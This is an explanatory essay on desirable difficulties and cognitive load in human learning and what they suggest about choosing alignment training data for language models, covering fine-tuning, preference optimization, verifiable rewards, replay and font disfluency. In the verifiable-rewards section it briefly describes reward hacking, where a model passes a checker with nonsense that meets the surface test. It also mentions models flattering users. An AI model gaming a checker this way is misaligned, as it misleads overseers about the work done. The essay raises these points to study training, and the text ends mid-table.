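# Desirable Difficulties, Cognitive Overload and the Choice of Training Data for Aligning AI Models

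## How people and language models learn, and what "difficult" means for each

In the psychology of learning, a desirable difficulty is a condition of practice that makes a learner do worse at the time but remember more later. Cognitive overload occurs when a learner faces more new material than the mind can hold at once. The two can look alike to an observer. Suppose two students are asked to factor x² + 5x + 6. One learned the method last week and has half forgotten it. She remembers that two numbers have to multiply to 6, tries 1 and 6, multiplies out the brackets, gets 7x, and after ten minutes arrives at 2 and 3. A week later she can probably still do it. The other student has never understood what the brackets stand for. He also spends ten minutes on the problem and makes mistakes, but he learns nothing he could use on the next one.

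Developers who train AI language models choose the examples that shape how a model behaves. Like teachers, they have to decide how hard those examples should be.

### Learning in people

The term "desirable difficulties" comes from the psychologist Robert Bjork. In *Memory and Metamemory Considerations in the Training of Human Beings* (1994), he argued that methods that speed up progress during training can fail to support later performance, while methods that seem to hinder the learner can improve it. In *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way* (2011), he and Elizabeth Bjork listed the main desirable difficulties: varying the conditions of practice, mixing topics rather than grouping them, spacing out study sessions, and taking tests instead of doing more reading.

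They also stress that a difficulty is desirable only if it meets two conditions. It must prompt learners to take in and recall information in ways that support learning, comprehension and memory, and learners must have the background knowledge and skills to respond to it successfully. Noise from a pneumatic drill outside the classroom doesn't meet the first condition, because coping with it doesn't help students learn algebra. The student who could not read the brackets lacked the knowledge that the second condition requires.

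In *Introducing Desirable Difficulties Into Practice and Instruction* (2023), Bjork and Bjork admit that they have sometimes regretted the phrase "desirable difficulties", partly because a teacher may conclude that any added difficulty helps. They write that the right level of difficulty depends on what a student already knows. They also slightly relax the requirement that learners succeed, saying that a learner who tries to produce an answer should either succeed or at least recall some relevant knowledge.

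All of this rests on an older distinction between performance and learning. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines performance as the temporary changes that a teacher can observe during or right after practice, and learning as the relatively permanent change that supports long-term retention and transfer, the use of a skill in new settings. The paper describes a classic 1930 experiment in which Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put rats in a maze every day for 17 days. Rats that always found food at the goal made the fewest errors, and rats that never found any made the most. A third group found no food until day 11 and did as badly as the unrewarded rats until then. Once the food appeared, their errors fell almost at once to the level of the rats that had always found it. They had been learning the maze all along, but their performance hadn't shown it. In classrooms,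 the more common worry is the reverse, that students' scores rise during practice but they remember little a week later.

Bjork and Bjork explain the gap with two quantities for every item in memory. Storage strength is how firmly the item is embedded among related knowledge. Retrieval strength is how easily the person can recall it now, which depends on how recent the item is and what cues are present. If someone has lived at the same address for years, that address is high in both. The address of a shop they first visited this morning has high retrieval strength but very little storage strength. The name of their best friend from primary school may be firmly stored but hard to recall. A point they did not follow in a lecture is low in both.

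Current performance depends only on retrieval strength. Storage strength, which Bjork and Bjork assume never falls once a person has gained it, slows later forgetting and speeds relearning. When storage strength is high, studying an item again restores a lot of retrieval strength. But the higher the retrieval strength at that moment, the less storage strength the extra study adds. Someone who rereads a page they finished a minute ago therefore gains almost nothing that lasts, while someone who works to recall it after a few days gains more if they succeed. The theory also holds that recalling an item has a stronger effect than restudying it. Researchers can't measure storage strength directly, so they infer it from a test after a delay.

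Working memory is the small store in which a person holds whatever they are thinking about. George Miller estimated that it holds about seven items, and Nelson Cowan later estimated about four "chunks", which are meaningful groups such as 911. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* collects estimates that vary with the material, from around eight digits down to one or two shaded cubes. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes work by Chen and Cowan in which people held about three chunks when experimenters kept them from silently rehearsing a list.

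Cognitive load is the demand that a task makes on this store. Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (2019), in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*, explain it through element interactivity, the number of parts that a learner has to hold in mind together. Chemical symbols have low interactivity because a student can learn them one at a time, while an equation has high interactivity. The number of elements also depends on what the learner knows. A fluent reader takes in the word "characteristics" as a single element, while someone new to the Roman alphabet has to piece together a row of unfamiliar shapes. Sweller and colleagues call the load that comes from the material, given what the learner knows, intrinsic. They call the load that comes from how a teacher presents the material extraneous, and recommend reducing it. This seems to contradict Bjork's advice. Pyke, Lunau and Javadi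 (2024), in *Does difficulty moderate learning?*, propose raising difficulty when element interactivity is low, as with pairs of words, and lowering difficulty when interactivity is high, as with complex problem-solving.

The zone of proximal development, an idea of the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, is the distance between what a child can do alone and what the same child can do with help. His *The Problem of Teaching and Mental Development at School Age* (2017 translation) describes two children who both test at a mental age of seven. With leading questions and demonstrations, one solves problems two years above that level and the other only half a year above it. The first child therefore has a much larger zone, despite the same test result. Teachers now call such help scaffolding when they withdraw it as the learner improves.

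### Learning in a language model

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, determine those probabilities. Training changes the weights many thousands of times.

The training program first computes a loss, a single number that is large when the model's output is far from the target. If the model gave the correct next token a probability of 0.1, the usual loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. At a probability of 0.9 it is about 0.1. The program then computes the gradient, which tells for each weight how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Finally it moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

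$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta)$$

Here θ is all the weights, ∇ℒ is the gradient of the loss, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size.

A student who cannot read brackets gets little from the solution on the board, but this rule has no equivalent of being lost. It changes the weights whether or not the model had what it needed to use the example, and the change is generally larger when the model gave the answer a low probability. An example that is too hard for a model may therefore harm it instead of just being wasted.

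A model can also pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, to distinguish it from in-weight learning, and it lasts only as long as the examples stay in the prompt. The prompt is perhaps the closest thing a model has to working memory, though it holds thousands of tokens and a person's working memory holds only a few chunks.

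Developers begin with pre-training on an enormous body of text, which supplies most of a model's knowledge. Post-training then shapes how the model uses it. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published recipe, trains a model on example answers, then on preferences between answers, then on tasks that can be checked automatically. The open model family in *Olmo 3* (2025) follows the same order. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used the Olmo 3 mix for the first two of these stages, with 2.1 million example answers and 150,000 preference pairs. Much of that data is mathematics and reasoning practice. Alignment training data is the part that shapes how a model behaves rather than what it can do, though in practice the distinction is not always clear.

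**Supervised fine-tuning.** This stage trains the model on prompts paired with example responses, using the next-token loss (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). Suppose a user asks for a glowing review of a restaurant they have never visited. The example response declines to invent a visit and offers to help review a place the user knows. At each position in that response, training raises the probability of the token that appears there, given everything before it. The model never writes its own answer. In the Bjorks' terms, this resembles study more than a test, although the comparison is loose because the model does have to predict each token.

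**Preference training.** Sometimes it is easier to judge which of two answers is better than to write a good one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give a case where the choice matters: a model should know about a misconception that half of all people believe, and it should certainly not assert it in half of its answers. A preference pair for this might consist of the prompt "Do we use only ten per cent of our brains?", a preferred answer that corrects the belief, and a rejected answer that confirms it. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains on such pairs with this loss:

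$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\ln\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The score r̂ of any answer y to the prompt x is

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

- x is the prompt, y_w the preferred answer (w for "win") and y_l the rejected one (l for "lose").
- 𝒟 is the dataset of such triples, and 𝔼 takes the average over it.
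- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training, with weights θ, gives answer y to prompt x.
- π_ref is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy that is normally the model as supervised fine-tuning left it.
- β is a positive number that sets how strongly training holds the model near the reference.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and ln is the natural logarithm.

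The score for an answer is positive if the new model gives it a higher probability than the old model did, and negative if it gives it a lower one. Rafailov and colleagues treat this score as an implicit reward. The reward gap is the preferred answer's reward minus the rejected answer's. At the start of training the two models are identical, so the gap is 0, σ(0) is one half, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of the correct answer about brains and halves that of the wrong one, with β at 0.1, the gap rises to 0.139 and the loss falls to 0.626.

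The formula replaces a longer procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers fit a separate reward model to people's choices and then train the language model to maximize the reward minus β times a penalty for drifting from the reference. The ideal model for that objective multiplies the reference probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the reward, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for r gives β ln(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of choices, the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. The prompt term cancels in that difference, leaving the DPO loss.

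Difficulty affects DPO training because the gradient gives the most weight to the pairs that the model gets most wrong. Each pair's weight is σ(*r*<sub>rejected</sub> − *r*<sub>preferred</sub>), where σ is the logistic function and *r* is an answer's implicit reward. The weight starts at one half for every pair, then rises towards 1 if the model puts the pair in the wrong order and falls towards 0 if the model orders it correctly by a wide margin.

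*Tulu 3* introduced the name **reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards** for training in which the model writes its own attempts and a fixed program marks each one right or wrong. The data that *OLMo-Detect* lists for this method combine two sets of mathematics problems with prompts whose instructions can be checked. Alignment examples must be checkable too. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a medicine leaflet that stays under 100 words and includes the emergency telephone number, and the program counts the words and looks for the number. If three of eight attempts pass, the pass rate is 3/8, and the usual algorithms make those three more likely and the other five less likely. No one shows the model a good answer, so it can build only on what it already gets right some of the time. The program would also pass ninety words of nonsense that included the right number, which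 would be an example of reward hacking, or earning the reward without doing the intended task.

All of these methods change the same weights that store the rest of what the model has learned. A network that trains for long on one kind of material can get worse at another, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. For example, narrow safety training might improve a model's refusals but worsen its arithmetic. In Bjork and Bjork's account, a person who forgets something has lost access to it but still has it stored, and some loss of access even helps the next round of study. In a network, by contrast, new training can overwrite the weights that stored the earlier learning. Developers often mix older material into the new data to limit this forgetting.

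The two fields also report results on different scales. Psychologists usually give an effect size, written d or g, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread (g also includes a small correction for small samples). If one class averages 74 points and another 70, with a standard deviation of 10, then d is 0.4. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average student in the better class outscores about 66% of the other class. Studies of models mostly report percentage points of accuracy or the share of comparisons that a model wins. They often compare only a handful of training runs, so they have no population of learners from which to calculate a comparable standard deviation. The size of a d of 0.4 in a classroom therefore cannot be compared with that of a four-point gain on a benchmark, and findings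 from one field can inform the other only about the direction and cause of an effect.

### What counts as difficult for a model

A teacher who calls a problem hard usually means that students tend to get it wrong. For models, researchers use at least four measures.

| Measure | How to compute it | A hard item is one where |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Take the negative log-probability that the model gives to the example answer | the model finds the answer improbable |
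| Pass rate | Sample several attempts and count the share that succeed | the model seldom succeeds |
| Reward gap | Subtract the rejected answer's implicit reward from the preferred answer's | the gap is small or negative |
| Human rating | Ask people to grade the item, or count how many solve it | people struggle |

Each row has variants. *Four Quadrants of Difficulty* (2026) sorts such signals by whether they come from people or from a model, and by whether they depend on a particular task. For example, how unlikely a sentence is under a pre-trained model can be measured without a task, but human annotators can disagree only once they have something to label. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) separates a model's expected success rate from success or failure under a fixed rule, such as "at least one of K attempts is right". Under that rule, a question that a model answers correctly one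 time in ten will probably count as a failure with one attempt, but almost certainly as solved with 50.

Some of the measures agree. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded, for each of 300 preference pairs, the training step after which a model's reward gap stayed above 0.4. The pairs fell into much the same order across four models and ten subsets of training data for each. The DPO loss on pairs outside the training set gave nearly the same ranking, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.93. Some of that agreement follows from the definition of the loss, which is −ln σ of the reward gap. The stable order is more interesting because it suggests that difficulty is not just a product of one training run.

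Loss and pass rate can diverge more easily. A model may solve a problem on every attempt yet assign a low probability to the wording of the example answer, which makes the problem hard by loss but easy by pass rate.

The widest disagreements are between models and people. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) estimated difficulty from models' results with item response theory, a statistical method that uses right and wrong answers to place questions and test-takers on one scale. On ARC, a set of school science questions, these estimates had a weak positive correlation with the human measures. On the harder MMLU-Pro, the correlation was mostly absent or negative. Other work finds more agreement. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), models' accuracy on French quiz questions fell from 0.60 at the beginner level to 0.48 at the expert level, as the labels predict. But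 on the topics models knew least, their accuracy stayed close to chance at every level, while that of the five French speakers who took the same questions declined gradually. It seems that a question is hard for a model when the training data held little about the subject, and that a beginner's question on an obscure subject is then no easier than an expert's.

An individual item can be easy for people and hard for models, or the reverse. In the word puzzles of *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), 83% of people found "loll", but models missed it 98% of the time. On the Dutch word puzzles in *The Shared Word* (2026), models generally did better where more of the human judgments were correct, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgments had missed.

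Asking a model how difficult a task is doesn't help much. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of tasks from a graduate economics exam without solving them, and the ratings had a correlation of only −0.185 with the models' accuracy. The models could identify the very hardest tasks but mostly could not tell the others apart by difficulty.

This is a practical problem for alignment data, because someone who sets out to train on "hard" examples could end up with ones that are hard by one measure and easy by another. A moral dilemma that troubles every human rater may have a stock, even-handed answer to which a model assigns high probability. No rater would call a request for exactly fifty words hard, but a model's pass rate on it may be near zero. This raises the questions of how hard the examples that teach a model how to behave should be, which of these measures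 to use, and how far the findings about human learners can help settle the matter.

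## Testing and spacing instead of rereading

In *A Meta-Analysis of Ten Learning Techniques* (2021), Donoghue and Hattie pooled the results of 242 studies and found that practice tests and spaced study were the most effective of the ten study techniques. Both are on the Bjorks' list of desirable difficulties, and both have long been tested in experiments on people. Those experiments matter for models too, because they show how misleading a measurement taken straight after training can be.

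### Recall against rereading

Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, gave 120 undergraduates two passages of just over 250 words each, one about the sun and one about sea otters. Every student read each passage for seven minutes. They then reread one passage for another seven minutes. For the other, they got a sheet with only the title on it and had seven minutes to write down whatever they could remember. They received no feedback. The researchers had divided each passage into 30 ideas for scoring, and the students recalled about 70% of them on this practice test.

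A third of the students took a final test five minutes later, a third after two days and a third after a week. At five minutes, students recalled 81% of the passage they had reread and 75% of the passage they had practised recalling (d = 0.52 in favour of rereading). After two days, they recalled 54% after rereading and 68% after a practice test. After a week, they recalled 42% after rereading and 56% after a practice test (d = 0.83 in favour of the practice test). Students remembered about as much a week after a practice test as they did two days after rereading.

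In a second experiment, 180 students each practiced one passage in a session split into four periods. At the end of the session, they also rated from 1 to 7 how well they expected to remember the passage in a week.

| Practice session | Times a student read the passage | Expected memory (1–7) | Recall after 5 minutes | Recall after a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four study periods | 14.2 | 4.8 | 83% | 40% |
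| Three study periods, one test | 10.3 | 4.2 | 78% | 56% |
| One study period, three tests | 3.4 | 4.0 | 71% | 61% |

The students who only read were the most confident and, a week later, remembered the least. The difference between taking one test and taking three is small enough that it could be due to chance. A weakness of this second experiment is that the groups spent unequal time on the passage. A study period lasted five minutes and a test lasted ten, so the group with three tests worked for 35 minutes and the group that only read worked for 20. The reversal also appeared in the first experiment, where every period lasted seven minutes.

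Extra exposure to the text can't explain these results, because a student who takes a test without feedback goes back over only what she manages to recall. Roediger and Karpicke favoured a mix of explanations. Students who practise recalling a passage are practising what they will have to do on the final test, and the effort of recall may also add detail to a memory or create new ways to retrieve it. Roediger and Karpicke suspected that tests work best soon after reading, when people can still recall a good deal. That fits the Bjorks' condition that learners must be able to respond to a difficulty successfully, as students did when they recalled 70% of a passage.

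In schools the gains tend to be smaller. *Testing frequency and student achievement* (Dietrichson, Seerup and colleagues, 2026) combined 59 studies of primary and secondary pupils. When the comparison condition had no practice tests, the average advantage of testing was 0.22 standard deviations in studies that compared different pupils, and 0.46 in studies that compared the same pupils under both conditions. Part of that difference may come from what the studies measured. Most of the same-pupil studies ended with a test identical to the practice test, often on word definitions or science facts, while about half of the results from different-pupil studies concerned a skill such as problem-solving. The number of practice tests made almost no difference once the analysis allowed for how often the comparison group took tests.

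### The dispute about complex material

In 2015, van Gog and Sweller argued that the benefit of testing shrinks as the material's element interactivity rises, and may disappear when interactivity is very high. An account of how a car's brakes work has higher element interactivity than a list of facts about sea otters, because the pistons, the fluid and the pedal make sense only in relation to each other. In van Gog and Sweller's view, recall helps largely by creating links between separate items. A good explanation already contains those links, so recall adds less, while rereading gives the learner time to follow them. They relied mainly on experiments with worked examples, which are problems with the solution written out. Students who alternated between examples and practice problems later did no better than students who only studied examples.

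Karpicke and Aue (2015), in *The Testing Effect Is Alive and Well with Complex Materials*, called this a dangerous claim that could discourage teachers from using a helpful method. They objected that van Gog and Sweller had judged the element interactivity of materials without measuring it. They used software to score how much ideas overlap from sentence to sentence in the texts. A text on black holes that had shown no testing effect scored at the 88th percentile. But a text about brakes scored higher, at the 98th, and practice at recalling it had helped students remember it and solve new problems. This check is useful, though overlap between sentences only roughly indicates how much a reader has to hold in mind at once.

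Their more telling objection is about what the students had to recall. In the black hole experiment, students filled in missing words in single sentences, which they could do without connecting one idea to another. In the worked-example experiments, they got each practice problem straight after the example, so the solution was still fresh and they had little to retrieve. Bjork's theory would predict little benefit from testing in that case. Karpicke and Aue also noted that the worked-example experiments together gave an average of d = 0.19 in favour of testing, with a margin of error that only just included zero. They interpreted this as a small effect, whereas van Gog and Sweller had seen no effect.

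Later reviews haven't moved that figure much. *A Meta-analytic Review of the Effectiveness of Spacing and Retrieval Practice*, by Murray, Horner and Göbel, looked only at mathematics and found seven studies that compared testing with restudy. The average effect was g = 0.18, and the interval again included zero. In exploratory analyses, Dietrichson and colleagues found that practice tests beat rereading in both kinds of study, by 0.22 and 0.50. The advantage over worked examples was 0.06 in studies with different pupils and −0.19 in the few comparisons that used the same pupils. Recall seems clearly better than rereading for facts and connected text, but for learning to solve problems it may be no better than studying a good solution. The timing of the final test also matters. In an experiment by Fazio that Murray and colleagues describe, students did better with worked examples on an immediate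 test and better with retrieval practice on a delayed one.

### Spacing, and why it works

A student who has three hours for a topic can spend them in one evening or in three sessions a week apart. Researchers call the single session massed practice and the separate sessions spaced or distributed practice. Mawson and Kang (2025) collected classroom studies for *The Distributed Practice Effect on Classroom Learning*. In these studies, students learned material from their own courses, spent the same time on it either way, and had at least a day between spaced sessions. Mawson and Kang took 31 effect sizes from 22 reports with more than 3,000 students, and the average was d = 0.54 in favour of spacing (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.77). If scores follow a bell curve, the average student in a spaced group outscored about 71% of those in a massed group.

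Donoghue and Hattie's estimate for spacing was larger, at d = 0.85, but they pooled laboratory and classroom studies. Laboratory experiments on spacing often use word lists and test people within ten minutes. Donoghue and Hattie report that most of the studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Ten Learning Techniques* measured surface knowledge or facts. Classroom tasks usually require more, such as applying a method to a problem with different numbers. Earlier reviews also found that spacing helps less when a task is complex.

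Even 0.54 may be too high. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which Mawson and Kang attribute to how small studies are run rather than to publication bias. The results also varied far more than chance would explain. The average for reading was slightly negative, while one study of 120 students reported a d of 3.11. Murray and colleagues had to leave that study out because they couldn't extract the figures they needed. Across 27 studies, they found g = 0.28 for spacing in mathematics, and 0.24 where researchers built the spacing into an ordinary course.

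Psychologists still disagree about why spacing helps. One account is that people pay less attention to something they have just seen, so a second look in a massed session adds little. Another is that seeing an item again after a gap prompts the learner to recall the first time, which strengthens the memory. A third is that the learner's surroundings and thoughts change from day to day, so spaced sessions attach a wider variety of cues to the memory, and a later test is more likely to match one of them.

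Smith and Scarf (2017), in *Spacing Repetitions Over Long Timescales*, found evidence that varied cues and harder recall don't fully explain the benefits of spacing. Young children learning words and adults learning skills do better with spacing even on an immediate test, when the learner's situation has hardly changed. If varied cues were the full explanation, massed practice should produce better results on that test. Spacing can also help without making recall harder. In one experiment, people who slept between two sessions on Swahili vocabulary recalled more at the second session than people who had stayed awake, and also remembered more on the final test.

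Smith and Scarf propose a biological explanation for why spacing helps. The brain takes time to stabilize a new memory, partly during sleep. Recalling the memory makes it unstable again, and the brain then has to store it again. They suggest that this second round of storage works better on a memory that has already had time to settle. This would also explain why a gap can be too long. Three-month-old babies who had learned to work a mobile over their crib kept the skill best when a reminder came after two days. After four days, most could no longer retrieve the memory, and the reminder did very little.

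Kornell (2025), in *Does Memory Accessibility Affect How Much We Learn from Studying?*, tested whether people learn more from restudying a word when it is hard to recall. Before some of the words came up again, participants read a sentence that hinted at the word, such as "The sea wave was huge" for "ocean". In the second of two experiments, with 145 people, the hints raised recall during practice from 31% to 61%. But final test scores were nearly the same, at 49% for words without hints and 50% for words with them, so making recall harder had not made people learn more. Kornell suspects that the benefit depends on actual forgetting between sessions. However, the final test came immediately after practice, so it may have missed a difference that would appear later. Roediger and Karpicke's results would also have been misleading if they had tested students only after five minutes.

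A learner's initial performance also appears to matter. *Initial Practice Performance Moderates the Distributed Practice Effect in Complex Procedural Knowledge* (2025) reports on 61 primary school pupils who practised mathematical problem-solving in either massed or spaced sessions. Spacing helped on average, but only pupils with medium scores in their first practice benefited; they had begun to learn the task but not mastered it. The sample is small, so the result is only suggestive, but it is what one would expect from the Bjorks' conditions for a desirable difficulty.

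### What could correspond to retrieval practice in a model

Recall itself changes memory in people, but a model's weights stay the same when it answers a question from what it learned in training. A separate training step has to compute a loss afterwards and adjust them. The closest equivalent to retrieval practice is therefore to let the model write its own answer and then train on it.

Suppose a developer wants a model to be less flattering. A user shares a café business plan that leaves out the rent, and asks whether it is ready to show to the bank. A member of staff could write a good reply for supervised fine-tuning. Alternatively, the model could write eight replies, a checker could discard those that don't mention the rent, and the model could train on the rest.

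Without the checker, this exercise would on average teach the model nothing. Let π(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y. Training on an answer pushes the weights in the direction ∇ ln π(y), which makes that answer more likely. If the model draws answers from its own distribution, the average push is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla \ln \pi(y) = \sum_y \nabla \pi(y) = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

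Each answer becomes more likely at the expense of the others when it is sampled, and over many samples these changes cancel out, leaving only random drift. Roediger and Karpicke's students, by contrast, gained 14 percentage points over a week from a test that nobody marked. A model gains nothing systematic from an unmarked test, so any benefit has to come from the marking.

The checker changes the outcome but keeps the change small. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how far a new model has moved from an old one. To calculate it, we take answers from the new model, work out how many times more likely each is than it was under the old model, and average the logarithms of those ratios. Suppose three-eighths of the model's replies to the café owner mention the rent. A model that gave only those replies, in the same proportions as before, would make each of them 8/3 times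 as likely, so the divergence would be ln(8/3), or about 0.98. In general it is ln(1/p), where p is the pass rate, and no other model that always passes the check can be closer to the original by this measure.

By comparison, if the staff member's reply is 100 tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of one half, the whole reply has a loss of 100 × ln 2, or about 69. A model that always gave exactly that reply would have moved that far from where it started. Real fine-tuning is less extreme, because a dataset contains many different replies and developers stop long before the model can recite them. But the staff member's wording still pulls the model towards habits of phrasing that have nothing to do with rent.

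This gives a reason to expect less catastrophic forgetting when a model trains on its own checked answers. It is not proof, because a small change in replies about cafés could still come from changes to weights that matter for arithmetic. A fair experiment would train one model with each method until both mention the rent equally often, and then compare their arithmetic. Otherwise, a method could appear to cause less forgetting only because it taught the model less.

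Training on a model's own answers also has drawbacks. If all eight replies flatter the café owner, the checker will keep none of them. A reply that mentions the rent may still praise everything else too much, and training on it will reinforce the excessive praise along with the honesty.

### Replaying earlier examples

Spacing has a closer parallel in models than testing does, and a network with two weights, a and b, is enough to show it. Both weights start at 0. An old lesson requires a + b = 2, and a new lesson requires a = 0. Training on the old lesson with squared error loss brings both weights to 1. Training on the new lesson then brings a to 0 and leaves b at 1. The sum is now 1 instead of 2, so the network has lost half of the old lesson.

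If the developer now replays the old lesson, the weights move to 0.5 and 1.5. Another round of the new lesson takes a back to 0, but this time the sum falls only to 1.5. After one more replay and one more round of the new lesson, the sum is 1.75. The drop halves each time, and the network approaches a = 0 and b = 2, which satisfies both lessons. Repeating the old lesson many times at the outset would not have helped, because once the error is zero, the gradient is also zero and the weights don't change.

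Something similar holds for full-sized language models. With the usual loss, training pushes up the score of the correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. Just after training on an example, p might be 0.99 and the push 0.01. If later training lowers p to 0.5, the same example produces a push 50 times as large. This resembles the account of spacing in which people pay little attention to something they have just seen, but in the model an immediate repetition has little effect because there is hardly any error left to correct.

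The biological account has no obvious counterpart in AI models. A model doesn't sleep, and its weights don't change during a month on a server, so the gap has to be measured by the amount of other training in between. The babies' four-day limit applies only partly to models. A developer who has kept the original example answers can replay them after any gap, because supervised fine-tuning works whether or not the model has retained anything. If the developer relies on the model's own attempts, the situation is closer to the babies', because the checker has nothing to reward once the model never produces the right behaviour.

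Replay also can't reconcile contradictory lessons. If one lesson requires the weight a to be 1 and another requires it to be 0, alternating between them only moves the weight back and forth. A company may face this conflict if it trains a sales assistant to agree with customers and then mixes in old examples of candid advice. It would have to decide when the assistant should agree and when it should be candid, and write examples that show the difference.

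### Alignment after later training

The closest equivalent of Roediger and Karpicke's one-week test is to check a model's behaviour after it has trained on something else. Models routinely go through such training, since post-training has several stages and customers may then fine-tune the finished model on their own documents. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data are harmless. A score from the end of the alignment stage therefore corresponds to the five-minute test.

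To find out whether harder alignment examples are a desirable difficulty, a developer could train one copy of a model on easy cases and another on hard ones, and measure both. The developer would then give both copies the same further training, perhaps on ten thousand questions about tax law, and measure them again. If the models followed the same pattern as the students, the copy trained on easy cases might, for example, give candid advice 95% of the time at first and 70% afterwards, while the copy trained on hard cases might go from 90% to 85%. A developer who looked only at the first measurement would then choose the wrong training data.

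The second measurement needs some care because later training, unlike a week's wait, can itself change the behavior being measured. Training on tax questions, for example, might reward blunt answers and make a model look more candid than its alignment training left it. Testing after several different kinds of later training would better show what lasts.

It would also be useful, and easy, to measure how quickly a model relearns a lost behaviour, since fast relearning is a sign of high storage strength in the Bjorks' theory. If the café behaviour took four thousand examples to teach but only forty to restore, the model probably kept most of what it had learned, despite the tax questions. In that case, a short replay at the end of training may help more than harder examples at the start.

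## Hard-to-read fonts and complicated sentences

Practice tests and spaced study make students work harder on the material itself. A simpler way to make studying harder is to print the text in a hard-to-read font. In 2011, two experiments suggested that this also helps students learn, but most later experiments found that it doesn't. The reason it doesn't matters to anyone who picks training examples because they look difficult.

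### The 2011 experiments

Diemand-Yauman, Oppenheimer and Vaughan (2011), in *Fortune Favors the Bold (and the Italicized)*, asked 28 people to learn about three invented species of aliens, each with seven features such as its diet and eye colour. Some read the lists in black 16-point Arial, and others in smaller, grey Comic Sans or Bodoni. Everyone studied for 90 seconds, spent about 15 minutes on unrelated tasks and then answered seven questions. Those who had read the grey type got 86.5% right, compared with 72.8% for those who had read the Arial.

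The researchers then ran a test with 222 students at a high school in Ohio. They chose courses in which one teacher taught at least two classes, and randomly assigned each class to normal or altered worksheets and slides. The altered versions used fonts such as Haettenschweiler and Monotype Corsiva. When the researchers had only a paper copy, they moved it up and down during photocopying to blur the text. The units lasted from a week and a half to nearly a month, and the students then took their usual exams. Those with the altered materials scored higher (d = 0.45).

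Diemand-Yauman and colleagues attributed this to disfluency, the feeling that something is difficult to process. They proposed that people who struggle to read a text feel less sure they have mastered it, so they think about it more carefully. Cognitive load theory predicts the opposite, because deciphering bad print adds extraneous load.

The classroom result is weaker than you would expect from the number of students. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes, but their statistical test treated every student as an independent case. If one class had stronger students, their higher scores would look like an effect of the font. In regular physics, the two groups differed by 1.55 standard deviations. The average gap in the other five courses was 0.24, and in chemistry the students with normal materials did slightly better.

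### Failed replications

Grey Comic Sans is unusual as well as hard to read, so it may simply have caught people's attention. *Fortune is fickle* (Rummer, Schweppe and Schwede, 2015) tested this by repeating the alien experiment three times, with 201 people in total. Each person studied five lists, four in one font and one in the other. If novelty helped, people should have remembered a single grey list among four clear ones especially well. Neither the font nor its novelty detectably affected memory. In the first experiment, people whose lists were mostly grey spent about 65 seconds on each list, against 48 seconds for the others, but remembered no more.

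*Null Effects of Perceptual Disfluency on Learning Outcomes* (Xie, Zhou and Liu, 2018) combined the results of 25 articles, which had 3,135 participants in total. Most used hard-to-read fonts, and a few used poor audio or hesitant speech.

| Effect of disfluent material on | d | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | −0.01 | −0.13 to 0.11 |
| Transfer | 0.03 | −0.19 to 0.24 |
| How well learners expected to remember | −0.43 | −0.65 to −0.20 |
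| Study time, when learners set their own pace | 0.52 | 0.27 to 0.76 |

The evidence therefore supports the first steps of the 2011 explanation. Learners feel less sure of disfluent material and spend longer on it, but on average they don't remember more of it.

Other researchers later found mistakes in the recall data, including two results with the wrong sign, one in each direction. They could not reproduce some of the other effect sizes for recall, though the transfer result held up better. The individual results also varied more than chance would explain, so an average near zero could hide a benefit in some situations. Xie and colleagues checked 13 possible reasons for the variation, including prior knowledge and study time, and none accounted for it.

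### Sans Forgetica

Perhaps researchers hadn't yet found the right amount of disfluency. In 2018, academics in psychology, marketing and graphic design released Sans Forgetica, a typeface with letters that slant backwards and have gaps in them. In their first experiment, 96 students remembered 69% of word pairs in this design, and 61% in both a milder and a more extreme one. But they also remembered 68% in an ordinary typeface, so Sans Forgetica had almost no advantage over normal print. In a second experiment, 303 students remembered 57% of the information from passages in Sans Forgetica and 50% from passages in Arial. The typeface got a lot of press coverage, although the team had not published these results in a peer-reviewed journal.

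In *Disfluent Difficulties Are Not Desirable Difficulties*, Taylor, Sanson and colleagues tried to replicate the results in four experiments with 882 people. The first confirmed that Sans Forgetica feels harder to read than Arial, with average difficulty ratings of 3.0 and 2.3 on a seven-point scale. The other three tested memory.

| What people studied | People | Sans Forgetica | Arial | Difference in points (95% interval) | d |
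|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs, each shown for a tenth of a second | 156 | 40.3% | 50.5% | −10.3 (−14.2 to −6.4) | −0.42 |
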